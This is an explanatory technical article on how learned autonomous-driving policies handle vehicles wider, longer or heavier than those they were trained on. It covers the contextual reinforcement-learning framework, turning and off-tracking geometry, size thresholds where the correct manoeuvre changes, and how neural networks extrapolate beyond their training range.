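# Learned driving policies on vehicles larger than those they were trained on

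## What it means to drive a vehicle outside the training range

A driving policy is a function, now usually a neural network, that turns a vehicle's observations into steering and speed commands, or into a path for a simpler controller to follow. Engineers train it on a limited set of vehicles, and eventually someone wants to use it on a vehicle outside that set. Suppose a team trains a policy in simulation on cars between 1.5 and 2.5 metres wide, with a new width for every drive, and then uses it to drive a vehicle 2.6 metres wide. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this range of widths for passenger cars.

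The new vehicle is 2.6 metres wide, 5 centimetres more on each side than the widest car in training. In a 3-metre gap, that leaves 20 centimetres a side instead of 25, so a policy that drove it like a 2.5-metre car would often avoid a collision. But training doesn't guarantee that the policy will do even that, because it was never rewarded or penalised for driving a vehicle this wide. Its behaviour at 2.6 metres is a by-product of what it learned at other widths.

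### Where a driving policy comes from

The term "driving policy" once had a narrower meaning. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos, 2019) placed the driving policy between route planning, which picks the roads, and low-level control, which works the wheel and pedals. Its policy chose goals on a three-lane freeway, such as changing lanes or braking at a given rate. In many newer "end-to-end" systems, one network turns camera images into a path or control commands. Both count as driving policies here. The ego vehicle is the vehicle that the policy controls.

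Imitation learning is the oldest way to train a driving policy. *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving* (2023) traces it back to ALVINN, an early driving network. In imitation learning, a network receives recordings of what an expert observed and did, and training adjusts it until its outputs match the expert's. The expert can be a program, as in *MVAdapt*, where Oh and Park (2026) took demonstrations from the rule-based autopilot in CARLA, an open-source simulator that renders city streets as camera images. They trained a network to predict points along the autopilot's path. The known weakness of imitation learning is that the network never acts during training, so once it drives, small errors carry it into positions that the recordings don't contain. Vehicle size adds another problem, because a recording made in a narrow car shows only the margins that suit a narrow car.

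Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with trial and error. At each time step the policy observes the situation and picks an action, and the simulator returns a new situation and a numerical reward. Makantasis and colleagues wanted their policy to avoid crashes and road departures, hold a desired speed, and brake, accelerate and change lanes as little as possible. Training pushes the policy towards actions that raise the total reward over time. Training is closed-loop, meaning each action changes the next observation, so the policy also learns from the consequences of its own mistakes.

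A driving policy needs other traffic to train against, and in self-play the policy drives that traffic too. In Xiong and colleagues' system, a single set of network weights controls every moving car in the scene. The traffic improves as the policy does, which *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes as an automatic curriculum. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) contrasts this with imitating a fixed and narrow set of human demonstrations.

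Self-play needs on the order of billions of steps, and CARLA is poorly suited to supplying them. According to Wu and colleagues, rendering limits it to tens of frames per second. Their own simulator, which uses CARLA's synthetic towns as some of its maps, reduces the world to boxes, lines and speeds and handles 1.3 million agent-steps per second on one server-grade graphics processor. Xiong and colleagues trained their policy this way for 96 hours on 16 processors, over 2.4 billion simulated kilometres.

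Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or road departures. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites this figure and describes a reproduction attempt that fell short of it. Gigaflow's evaluation placed the policy among copies of itself, as in training, and did not test a new vehicle size.

### Width as a context

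In reinforcement learning, a contextual Markov decision process models tasks that share a structure but differ in some fixed property, called the context. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* (2024) describes the context as an aspect of the environment or of the agent that stays constant for a while and affects the agent's behaviour. For a drive, the context includes the ego vehicle's width, length, wheelbase (the distance between the axles) and mass.

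Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the whole thing as a tuple. With slightly simplified symbols it reads:

M = (S, A, O, R, T, C, φ, p(s | c), p(c))

S is the set of possible states of the road, which describe where everything is and how fast it moves. A is the set of actions and O the set of observations. R is the reward, and T gives the probability of each next state after an action. C is the set of possible contexts, φ produces an observation from a state and a context, p(s | c) is the distribution of starting states for a given context, and p(c) is the distribution of contexts. c is a context and not just another part of the state because T assigns zero probability to any step that changes it, so a vehicle's width, for example, stays fixed throughout a drive.

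Generalisation enters when training and testing use different contexts. The learner gathers experience only from a training set Cₜᵣₐᵢₙ, and its score is the average total reward over a testing set Cₜₑₛₜ:

J(π) = average of Return(π, c) over contexts c drawn from Cₜₑₛₜ

Here π is the policy, and Return(π, c) is its expected total reward in a drive with context c. In the running example, Cₜᵣₐᵢₙ contains the widths from 1.5 to 2.5 metres and Cₜₑₛₜ contains only 2.6. The transfer is zero-shot because the policy gets no training on the new vehicle before the test. Kirk and colleagues' definition allows Cₜᵣₐᵢₙ and Cₜₑₛₜ to overlap. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) excludes overlap in its tests on unfamiliar race cars, and there is no overlap in the 2.6-metre example either.

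Width is an unusual context because it acts mostly through the reward, R. A wider body hardly changes how a car moves along an empty road, but it changes which positions count as a collision. It affects T, the way the world moves, only at the moment of contact. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) lets the context change only T, as gravity or friction would, and keeps the reward the same. The formulation by Kirk and colleagues can represent width's effects because both R and T can depend on the context, c.

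### Inside the range, outside it, and odd combinations

A policy must interpolate to drive a car 2.03 metres wide, because that width lies inside the training range even if no training car had exactly that width. To drive the 2.6-metre vehicle, it must extrapolate. Kirk and colleagues see "no reason to expect" standard reinforcement learning methods to behave correctly at values that training never included. They say this requires something extra, such as prior knowledge, a helpful network structure or adaptation during use. They also consider it easier to go beyond the range of an ordered quantity than to cope with a wholly new category, and width is an ordered quantity.

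A vehicle can be unfamiliar to a policy even when each of its measurements is ordinary. For example, if width and length rise together in the training fleet, from small city cars at 1.6 by 3.6 metres to vans at 2.4 by 5.4, then a test vehicle 2.4 metres wide and 3.6 metres long combines a width and a length that never appeared together in training. The policy has had no chance to learn that the two can vary separately, which matters because width and length affect a turn in different ways.

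Kirk and colleagues call such cases combinatorial interpolation, but they define the term in two ways that can conflict. They describe it as familiar values in an unseen combination, but they also require the test case to lie within the convex hull of the training cases, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around them. In their own example, training varies friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity held at 1, or gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction held at 1. They count a test with both at 0.5 as combinatorial interpolation, although that point lies outside the hull. The wide, short vehicle also combines familiar values but lies outside the hull, so calling it interpolation would make it sound safer than it is.

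Whether an unusual combination of width and length falls outside the training range depends on how engineers sample the training vehicles. Xiong and colleagues sampled width and length separately, with lengths from 3.5 to 5.5 metres, so their range includes a car 2.4 metres wide and 3.6 metres long. A fleet copied from real car models would probably have no car that short and wide.

### Whether the policy has access to the size

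The same 2.6-metre vehicle poses a different problem depending on what reaches the network.

The simplest arrangement is to supply the vehicle's dimensions as an input, which makes the policy a conditioned policy. Xiong and colleagues include the sampled geometry of the ego vehicle among the numbers that describe it. Oh and Park supply length, width and height along with mass, wheelbase and engine data. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *EA-Nav* that, for mobile robots, the same camera view can call for different actions from bodies of different sizes, and a network that receives only the view has no basis for choosing between them. On the 2.6-metre vehicle, a conditioned policy receives an accurate number that it never received in training.

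Giving a policy an accurate description of its vehicle does not guarantee better driving. In *The One RING*, Eftekhar, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) trained an indoor robot policy on a million random body shapes, once with a full description of the body and once with none. On 2,000 random bodies, the version with the description succeeded slightly more often, 69.4% against 67.6%, but its collision rate was no better, at 8.0% against 7.8%. They suggest that the cameras may already show most of what matters, or that many collisions involve objects the robot never sees. Grooten and colleagues got a mixed result with unusual race cars, which were outliers on many properties, not just size. On one track, a policy with access to the car's true properties finished laps with 91% of the cars, against 95% for a policy that saw only the current situation. On the Nürburgring, the policy with access did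 better, 90% against 82%. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports earlier findings that direct access to the context does not always help, and says that how best to use it remains an open question.

A policy that isn't given the vehicle's dimensions may still be able to infer them from how the vehicle responds, but it needs a memory to do so. Grooten and colleagues give their networks the last 50 pairs of observation and action. During training, one network receives the true context and compresses it into a short code, while another learns to reproduce that code from the history alone. Only the history-based network is used at test time. When they varied the engine power and mass of a single car beyond the training range, this policy completed laps in 99.9% of the settings, compared with 98.8% for a policy with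 no history, and it was faster.

Finally, a policy may have no way to detect that a vehicle is outside its training range. Oh and Park note that end-to-end driving research usually trains and tests on one fixed car. The model they started from was trained only on CARLA's 2017 Lincoln MKZ, so its training range is a single point. It scored above 80 out of 100 on the Lincoln and averaged 19 across a set of 27 CARLA vehicles, which differ in mass and engine as well as in size. A memoryless policy trained on many sizes without the size as an input, a form of domain randomisation, is in much the same position, although it can learn a compromise, such as leaving room for the widest car in training. On the 2.6-metre vehicle, nothing in that policy's input is unusual, so it drives as before, with a body 5 centimetres too wide on each side for the margin it learned.

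### Why driving history reveals mass but not width

The middle case, inferring the context from history, works for mass because the evidence is available as soon as the car accelerates. The same engine force accelerates a 2,000-kilogram car a quarter less than a 1,500-kilogram one, so a policy that stores its last few commands can detect the difference within a second or so. Evidence of the wheelbase isn't available until the first bend.

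Width leaves almost no such trace. Simulators commonly move cars with the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one. In its simplest form the rate at which the car turns is

v · tan(δ) / L

where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the wheelbase. Width does not appear. It enters the simulation of Wu and colleagues elsewhere, in the check for whether the car's rectangle overlaps another rectangle or crosses the edge of the road. Gigaflow takes this furthest: all its road users share the same bicycle dynamics, as *SHRED* (2026) observes, and a truck is just a bigger box. Real cars are less tidy, since the spacing of the wheels has some effect on how the body leans in a corner, but that is a faint signal and it concerns the wheels more than the bodywork.

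The only remaining evidence of the vehicle's width is whether it hits things. Passing through a 3-metre gap untouched shows that the vehicle is narrower than 3 metres, but not whether it is 2.5 or 2.6 metres wide. Only a very tight gap is informative, and a policy that has to drive into tight gaps to discover its width will hit some of them. Eftekhar and colleagues recorded a similar case with height, in which a simulated robot with a tall body but a low camera headed under a bed, struck it, and then went around. That is a reasonable way for a slow indoor robot to learn, but not for a bus passing a row of parked cars.

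A policy can sometimes infer a vehicle's width indirectly from its motion history. If the wide cars in training were also the heavy ones, a sluggish response suggests a wide body. This inference fails on a vehicle that is wide and light, a combination not seen in training, and it has no basis if the engineers drew width and mass independently. Success at inferring mass, as in the race-car experiment, is therefore weak evidence that a policy can infer width. Other sensors, such as a camera that sees the vehicle's own sides, could provide the missing information, but from images rather than motion.

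### A larger ego vehicle or larger traffic

"Tested with large vehicles" can mean that the policy drives a large vehicle or that it drives an ordinary car among large ones. The network of Xiong and colleagues processes these two kinds of size separately. One encoder takes the ego vehicle's geometry, and another takes the sizes, positions and speeds of nearby road users. A 2.6-metre truck in the next lane gives the second encoder an unfamiliar value but doesn't change the ego vehicle's geometry. Widening the ego vehicle changes its clearance to everything around it, including kerbs and walls on an empty street.

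In self-play, the other cars are copies of the policy and draw their sizes from the same range, so it is easy to confuse driving a vehicle of unfamiliar size with driving among such vehicles. If a tester widens every car in the scene to 2.6 metres, the policy has to handle an unfamiliar vehicle, unfamiliar neighbours and less free space on the streets, and any of these could cause a crash. To isolate the effect of the ego vehicle's width, the tester has to widen only that vehicle and leave the streets and other traffic unchanged.

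## How the correct manoeuvre changes with width, length and wheelbase

Whether a policy should respond to a slightly wider body depends on how much room the vehicle had to begin with. On a broad road the vehicle can carry on as before, but between two parked lorries it may have to stop. Length and wheelbase matter more in turns than on a straight road.

### Room on each side

When a vehicle of width w drives straight through the middle of a gap of width G, the clearance on each side is

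(G − w) / 2

No vehicle stays exactly in the middle of a gap. Suppose the gap is 2.9 metres wide and the vehicle's sideways error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The vehicle touches something if the error exceeds the clearance on either side.

| Vehicle width | Clearance per side | Probability of contact |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 m | 30 cm | 0.3% |
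| 2.5 m | 20 cm | 5% |
| 2.6 m | 15 cm | 13% |
| 2.8 m | 5 cm | 62% |

Tracking accuracy is the same in every row. To bring the 2.6-metre vehicle back to 5%, the controller would have to cut the standard deviation of its tracking error from 10 centimetres to 7.5, perhaps by slowing down. The 2.8-metre vehicle would need a standard deviation of 2.5 centimetres, and taking another route is usually better. A policy trained on the 2.8-metre vehicle would face the same narrow margin, so a rise in collisions alone does not show that a policy has failed to generalise.

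People seem to judge whether they can fit through a doorway by the ratio of its width to their own, as Warren and Whang found in 1987. *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (Shavit, 2026) cites their work but argues that no such ratio can determine whether a car can park, because that also depends on the paths the car can follow. A ratio can be misleading even when a vehicle only has to drive straight through a gap. If its steering error doesn't grow with its size, what matters is the difference between the gap's width and the vehicle's. A ratio that gives a 2-metre-wide car 20 centimetres on each side would give a 2.6-metre-wide vehicle 26 centimetres, which is more than it needs.

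In an ordinary straight lane, a small increase in width requires almost no change in driving. Lanes on US Interstate highways are normally 12 feet (3.66 metres) wide, though many city lanes are nearer 3 metres. In a 12-foot lane, a 2.5-metre vehicle has 58 centimetres on each side and a 2.6-metre vehicle has 53. Both should drive down the middle with the same steering and at the same speed. Georgia's driver-licensing agency, Georgia DDS, also advises truck drivers to stay centred, because a wide vehicle has little room to spare. A policy can therefore drive long stretches of highway where a little extra vehicle width should not change what it does.

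Legal limits keep most wide vehicles close to the 2.6-metre example. The EU's *Council Directive 96/53/EC* (1996), as amended, allows 2.55 metres in general and 2.60 metres for the bodies of "conditioned" vehicles, such as refrigerated lorries. The US limit was 96 inches (2.44 metres) from 1956. According to the Federal Highway Administration's guide *Federal Size Regulations for Commercial Motor Vehicles (CMVs)*, Congress raised it to 102 inches, about 2.6 metres, for buses in 1976 and for trucks in 1982. The Code of Federal Regulations (2007) lets Hawaii keep a limit of 108 inches (2.74 metres) and lets any state issue permits for wider vehicles. An ordinary lorry can therefore be 2.6 metres wide, but a 2.8-metre vehicle would normally need special permission.

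FHWA explains that the American legal width excludes mirrors and handholds. A simulator that uses this width for the vehicle's footprint, the rectangle of road its body covers, therefore omits parts that can hit things.

Length can go much further beyond a passenger-car training range than width can. The cars that Xiong and colleagues simulated were at most 5.5 metres long. The EU allows 12 metres for a rigid lorry, 13.5 for a two-axle bus and 16.5 for an articulated lorry. Even in a straight gap the extra length takes up room, because a vehicle is rarely perfectly parallel to the walls. At an angle θ, a vehicle of width w and length l needs a corridor of width

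w · cos θ + l · sin θ

A heading error that is harmless in a car can leave a bus stuck, because a longer vehicle takes up more width at the same angle. A vehicle 2.5 metres wide and 5 metres long, pointing 2 degrees off, needs a gap at least 2.67 metres wide. A 12-metre vehicle of the same width, at the same angle, needs 2.92 metres and does not fit the 2.9-metre gap.

### Why the rear wheels cut the corner

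The kinematic bicycle model is enough to work out what happens in a slow turn. In full, it has three equations:

rate of change of x = v · cos θ

rate of change of y = v · sin θ

rate of change of θ = v · tan(δ) / L

Here (x, y) is the midpoint of the rear axle, θ is the vehicle's heading, and v, δ and L are again the speed, steering angle and wheelbase. The first two equations hold because the rear wheels roll forwards and cannot slide sideways.

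If the driver holds the steering still, the vehicle moves in a circle around a point on the line through its rear axle. Dividing the speed by the turning rate gives the radius of the rear axle's circle, L / tan(δ). The front axle is a distance L ahead, at a right angle to that radius, so the front axle's radius R is the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle with the rear radius and the wheelbase as its other sides. The rear radius is therefore √(R² − L²). Off-tracking, the distance by which the rear wheels cut inside the path of the front wheels, is the difference:

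off-tracking = R − √(R² − L²)

When the front axle follows a circle of radius 12 metres, off-tracking is 0.36 metres for a car with a 2.9-metre wheelbase and 1.61 metres for a vehicle with a 6-metre wheelbase. Roughly doubling the wheelbase more than quadruples the off-tracking because the formula, which does not include width, is close to L² / 2R for gentle turns.

The longer vehicle also has to turn its front wheels further, by 30 degrees rather than the car's 14, to keep its front axle on the circle of 12-metre radius. If a policy gave the longer vehicle the car's 14 degrees, its front axle would follow a circle of almost 25-metre radius and probably run off the outside of the corner. If a lower-level controller corrected the steering so that the front wheels stayed on the car's path, the rear wheels would pass 1.25 metres further inside than the car's and could mount the kerb.

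Driving instructors teach the same geometry as rules for lane position. The Ontario government's *Steering forward and off track* tells truck drivers to keep the front wheels near the left side of the lane in a right-hand curve, so that the rear wheels don't drop off the pavement. In a left-hand curve they should keep to the right, so that the rear wheels stay out of the neighbouring lane.

The formula gives the off-tracking of a vehicle driving in a steady circle. In a 90-degree corner, a long vehicle may straighten up before its rear wheels settle onto their own circle, so its off-tracking can be less than the formula gives. FHWA engineers therefore simulate the whole manoeuvre. For the *Comprehensive Truck Size and Weight Limits Study*, they drove each simulated truck at 5 miles per hour through a 90-degree bend with a 41-foot (12.5-metre) radius and recorded the largest off-tracking of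 any axle.

Speed also limits the bicycle model, which ignores tyre slip. *An Iterative Algorithm to Symbolically Derive Generalized n-Trailer Vehicle Kinematics* (2025) addresses vehicles with any number of trailers, but even in its test with a single passenger car, the computed path drifted away from the GPS track. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) gives a rule of thumb that the model holds for a car while sideways acceleration stays below 0.5μg, where μ is the friction between tyre and road and g is gravity. On dry pavement with μ = 0.9, that means about 26 kilometres per hour in a turn with a 12-metre radius. FHWA notes that on a fast highway curve, a truck's rear axles may even run outside the path of the front one.

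### Overhangs and trailers

The wheels are only part of what has to fit. In a turn, the inner edge of the swept area, the area that the body passes over, comes from the side of the vehicle at the rear axle. The outer edge comes from the front corner on the far side. Oliveira, Ljungqvist and colleagues (2020), in *A Geometric Approach to On-road Motion Planning*, give both radii for a bus:

inner radius = R₁ − W/2

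outer radius = √((R₁ + W/2)² + (L + f)²)

R₁ is the radius of the rear axle's circle, W is the vehicle's width and f is the front overhang, the length of body ahead of the front axle. A 12-metre bus that is 2.55 metres wide, with a 6-metre wheelbase and overhangs of 2.7 metres at the front and 3.3 metres at the rear, sweeps a band 5.4 metres wide when its front axle follows the circle of 12-metre radius. A car 1.8 metres wide, with a 2.9-metre wheelbase and 0.9 metres of overhang at each end, sweeps a band 2.4 metres wide. Widening the bus by 10 centimetres adds about 9 centimetres to its band, while lengthening its wheelbase by a metre adds 77 centimetres.

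EU law also limits the width of this band. Every vehicle or combination must be able to turn within a ring with an outer radius of 12.5 metres and an inner radius of 5.3 metres, so the band can be at most 7.2 metres wide.

Since the swept area isn't centred on any one axle, keeping an axle on the centre line is the wrong target for a long vehicle. Oliveira and colleagues solved for the rear-axle path that leaves equal room on both sides. On a road whose centre line has radius R_road, their solution puts the rear axle inside the centre line by

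(L + f)² / (4 · R_road + 2W)

With R_road at 12 metres, the offset is 28 centimetres for the car and 1.43 metres for the bus. Another 10 centimetres of width would change the bus's offset by about 5 millimetres. Width therefore hardly affects where a bus should be positioned in an open curve, although it can determine whether the bus fits through a gap. When Oliveira and colleagues replaced an earlier objective that covered only the rear axle, their simulated bus stopped keeping close to the outer edge of a U-turn.

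The tail swings the other way. If a bus stands alongside a wall and pulls away with its wheels turned, the part of the body behind the rear axle moves towards the wall. Shavit gives the radius of the outer rear corner, from which the swing-out follows:

swing-out = √(r² + (R₁ + W/2)²) − (R₁ + W/2)

where r is the rear overhang. For the car above, this comes to 3 centimetres, which a policy can ignore. For the bus it is 46 centimetres, enough to strike someone standing at a stop. The EU's limit for buses is 60 centimetres, measured as the bus enters its turning circle.

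An overhang can also make a route possible. The planner in *Path Planning for Autonomous Bus Driving in Urban Environments* (2019) keeps the wheels on the road but lets the overhangs pass over "sweepable" areas beside it. In one tight passage, it could find a collision-free path only by letting the overhangs leave the road. Training on short cars gives a policy little incentive to learn this, because keeping the whole body over the road barely restricts where a short car can go.

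A trailer adds off-tracking of its own. If the hitch sits directly over the tractor's rear axle, the equations of Oliveira and colleagues give a total off-tracking of

R − √(R² − L₁² − L₂²)

where L₁ is the tractor's wheelbase and L₂ the distance from the hitch to the trailer's axle. With L₁ at 3.8 metres, L₂ at 8 and R again at 12, the trailer's wheels run 3.9 metres inside the tractor's front wheels. A rigid vehicle with a wheelbase of 11.8 metres would off-track by 9.8 metres, so the hinge helps a great deal. Ervin (2019), in *Axioms Relating Truck Size and Weight to Vehicle Controllability*, states that a tractor wheelbase 20% longer typically makes low-speed off-tracking modestly worse. In this example it goes from 3.9 metres to 4.3.

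Even a policy trained on a tractor-trailer can get the manoeuvre wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Navigation of Articulated Vehicles*, Attard (2023) trained policies to drive one through simulated roundabouts in CARLA. The best policy succeeded in 77% of test runs, and the failures Attard illustrates include trailers hitting the inside kerb on right turns. The policies were tested on the same vehicle they were trained on, so these collisions reflect the difficulty of the task rather than the effect of an unfamiliar vehicle size.

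At speed, a trailer can magnify the tractor's movements, so a driver who watched only the tractor could miss most of the trailer's off-tracking. In FHWA's simulated lane changes at 50 miles per hour, a two-trailer truck had its worst off-tracking, 23.2 inches (59 centimetres), when the tractor moved sideways by only 6 feet.

### Weight, braking and height

Larger vehicles are usually heavier, and this changes the correct speed as well as the correct path. Heavy trucks take longer to stop than cars, partly because their tyres grip less and their air brakes take time to act. The extra mass itself doesn't, in theory, lengthen a stop, because the available friction grows with the load. Highways England's *Driving around large vehicles and HGVs* warns other drivers that exceptionally wide loads are slower, take longer to stop and sometimes fill more than one lane.

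Long vehicles that accelerate slowly take longer to clear a junction. To cross a 7-metre road from a standstill, a 4.7-metre car has to travel 11.7 metres before its tail is clear, which takes 3.4 seconds at 2 metres per second squared. A 16.5-metre lorry has to travel 23.5 metres, which takes 8.2 seconds at 0.7 metres per second squared. Georgia's Department of Driver Services tells truck drivers that they may need a much larger gap in traffic than a car would, and more room still with a heavy load.

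Height limits how fast a vehicle can take a bend. A rigid vehicle tips over when its sideways acceleration exceeds g · t / 2h, where t is the distance between its left and right wheels and h is the height of its centre of mass. A car with t = 1.6 metres and h = 0.55 metres would tip at about 1.45 g, but its tyres would slide long before that. A loaded truck with both values at 2 metres would tip at 0.5 g, and its suspension and tyres lower the real limit further. But setting the wheels further apart makes a vehicle harder to tip, and Ervin associates a longer tractor wheelbase with slightly better resistance to spinning.

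In *Vehicle Type Specific Waypoint Generation*, Liu, Lavington and colleagues (2022) measured the combined effect in CARLA. They trained a separate controller for each of four vehicles, then tested each on paths from a traffic model that had no information about the vehicle. The car, the jeep and the small truck reached 80–100% of the points along these paths, while the fire truck reached 60–70%, even with a looser tolerance of 1.5 metres instead of 1. Liu and colleagues attribute the fire truck's poor control to its longer braking distance, larger turning radius and slower acceleration. Even in training, its controller reached only half the points in a sharp-braking exercise. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that a large vehicle may be unable to follow a path that suits most other vehicles.

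### Where the right decision switches

Most of the quantities discussed so far change smoothly with vehicle size. An extra centimetre of wheelbase requires slightly more steering, and an extra centimetre of width requires slightly more care. At certain sizes, though, a different manoeuvre becomes the correct one.

Meeting an oncoming car on a narrow street is the simplest case. The planner in *Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles* (2024) assumes that the ego vehicle keeps as close as it can to the road edge and the parked vehicles. It divides the road into places where two vehicles can and can't pass each other, then chooses where to let the other vehicle by. Suppose two rows of parked cars are 5.45 metres apart, the oncoming car is 2 metres wide, and the policy must leave 30 centimetres between the moving vehicles and another 30 between each of them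 and the parked cars. That leaves 2.55 metres for the ego vehicle. Any car in a training range of 1.5 to 2.5 metres wide should keep going, but a 2.6-metre-wide vehicle should stop before the parked cars begin, which might be 30 metres earlier.

Training on this street would therefore never have rewarded waiting. Narrower streets would have given the widest training cars a reason to wait, so a policy could in principle have learned the general rule. There is no safe compromise between proceeding and waiting, because a vehicle that creeps halfway along the row and then stops blocks both directions. This makes the switch between them awkward for a neural network whose output varies smoothly with width.

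Turns have a similar threshold. In a turn where the front axle follows a circle of 12-metre radius, a lorry 2.55 metres wide with 1.4 metres of front overhang and a 4-metre wheelbase sweeps almost exactly 12 feet, the width of an Interstate lane. With a longer wheelbase, it can't make that turn within the lane, however accurately it is steered. The driver then has to use space outside the lane, and the correct way to do this depends on the country and the junction. Georgia DDS tells drivers turning right to keep the rear of the vehicle close to the kerb and turn wide as they complete the turn. It tells them not to swing left at the start, because a driver behind may take this for a left turn and try to pass on the right. In Britain, where traffic drives on the left, *The Official Highway Code* warns cyclists that long vehicles may have to move right before turning left, and that their rear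 wheels then come very close to the kerb.

NZTA, New Zealand's transport agency, describes a way for heavy vehicles to turn right across traffic that differs from the usual car manoeuvre, in which the driver waits near the centre line. The heavy-vehicle driver signals left, pulls over to the left edge of the road, waits there until the way is clear, signals right for at least three seconds and then turns. A policy that had learned only the car manoeuvre could not produce this one by making its turn a little wider.

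The number of movements needed to park can change with the vehicle's dimensions. Shavit analysed one car, one bay and one starting position, and counted reversals, which are switches between forward and reverse gear. If the car drives in nose first with one reversal, it must come within 17.2 centimetres of the obstacles at some point. With two reversals, it can stay at least 28.3 centimetres away throughout. If it backs in, it can stay at least 44.1 centimetres away with one reversal.

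Shavit varied the required clearance rather than the size of the car, but keeping 18 centimetres clear all round requires about the same free space as a body that is 18 centimetres bigger on every side and only just avoids contact. If the car's body grew by that much while its wheels stayed where they were, driving in nose first would take two reversals, provided the first movement was forwards, while backing in would still take one. Given unlimited reversals, both methods can keep the same 50 centimetres of clearance, so testing only whether the larger car can eventually get into the bay would not reveal this difference.

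## What a neural network outputs for a size it has never seen

Rear-wheel off-tracking in a turn is a good test of extrapolation because the formula gives the right answer for every wheelbase. Suppose engineers train a small network to predict off-tracking for cars with wheelbases from 2.4 to 3.4 metres, with the front axle following a circle of 12-metre radius. They then use the network on a bus with a 6-metre wheelbase, whose true off-tracking on the same circle is 1.61 metres.

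### Many curves fit the same data

The curves in this table all match the true off-tracking of every training car to within 6 millimetres, but their predictions for the bus differ by more than a metre.

| Curve | Largest error on the training cars | Prediction for the bus |
|---|---|---|
| True formula | 0 | 1.61 m |
| L² / 23.6 | 2 mm | 1.53 m |
| True formula up to 3.4 m, then its tangent | 0 | 1.26 m |
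| One straight line | 6 mm | 1.13 m |
| True formula up to 3.4 m, then constant | 0 | 0.49 m |

Three of these curves fit the training cars perfectly, so no amount of data from the same range could show which one is right. In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) call extrapolation ill-posed because the true function could behave in infinitely many ways outside the training domain.

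Testing the network on cars held back from training doesn't help, because they come from the same range. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, put a limit on what such tests can achieve. Take two candidate curves with a root-mean-square gap of ε inside the training range, and n measurements with random errors of standard deviation σ. Whatever the test, for at least one of the two curves its chance of a correct verdict is no higher than

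Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The straight line in the table differs from the true curve by about 4 millimetres. With 100 measured turns and errors of 10 centimetres, the limit is 58%, little better than a coin toss. If the same 100 measurements came from vehicles with a 4-metre wheelbase, where the gap is 5 centimetres, the best test would be right more than 99% of the time.

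Which of the curves a network produces depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its design and training to produce some functions rather than others. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) also concludes that this bias governs extrapolation and the quality of the fit inside the data does not. Aguilar and colleagues trained two identical networks on a sine wave between −π and π, giving one of them x and the other sin x and cos x. Both had errors of 0.3% inside that range. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 155.9% and the second's was still 0.3%. Supplying sin x comes close to supplying the answer, but the errors inside the training range did not show that the networks would differ outside it.

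Networks of the same design can extrapolate differently to a vehicle size they have never seen. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that one training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use, in fields from medical imaging to language processing. Two driving policies that differ only in their random starting weights could therefore drive every training car equally well but handle a bus differently.

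### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Researchers understand extrapolation best in networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes a positive input through unchanged and outputs zero for a negative one. With a single input such as wheelbase, the network's output is a series of straight lines that meet at corners. Training moves the corners to follow the bends in the data, and after the last corner the output continues along the same straight line however large the input becomes.

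This alone guarantees only that the output eventually becomes straight, perhaps far from the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that as the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, the network's slope approaches a constant, and the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance travelled. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and training proceeds in infinitesimal steps. In the paper's experiments, ordinary networks of various depths and widths showed the same pattern. Just outside the training range, a straight line already accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the output.

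A linear extrapolation is correct only if the true function is also linear. The networks Xu and colleagues tested failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but they could extrapolate linear ones if the training data covered every direction around the origin.

The off-tracking curve is not straight. At a wheelbase of 3.4 metres it has reached 0.492 metres, and its slope, L / √(R² − L²), is 0.295. A network that continued along this tangent would predict

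0.492 + 0.295 × (6.0 − 3.4) = 1.26 metres

for the bus, which is 35 centimetres too little. If a planner relied on this figure to keep the rear wheels 30 centimetres from a kerb, they would run 5 centimetres over it.

The tangent is very accurate close to the training range, with an error of 2 millimetres at a wheelbase of 3.6 metres and less than 2 centimetres at 4 metres. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) relies on this kind of local accuracy, using linear approximations of the dynamics and the reward around one training context to train a policy for nearby ones. The method suits quantities that change smoothly. A collision penalty, however, jumps from zero to its full value at the width where the vehicle first touches something, and a tangent taken at a smaller width does not predict the jump.

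Later work has mostly confirmed the straight-line picture. In one-dimensional tests, *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) found that a standard ReLU network continues the trend it has at the edge of its data. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) fitted networks to x² between −3 and 3. Beyond x = 3, the ReLU network roughly followed the line 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. The outputs of networks built from GELU, a smoother unit common in transformers, also nearly always grew without limit in both directions. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) describes an exception, but it applies to test points close to the origin. Engineers often scale inputs so that zero is the middle of the training range, which puts a larger vehicle away from the origin.

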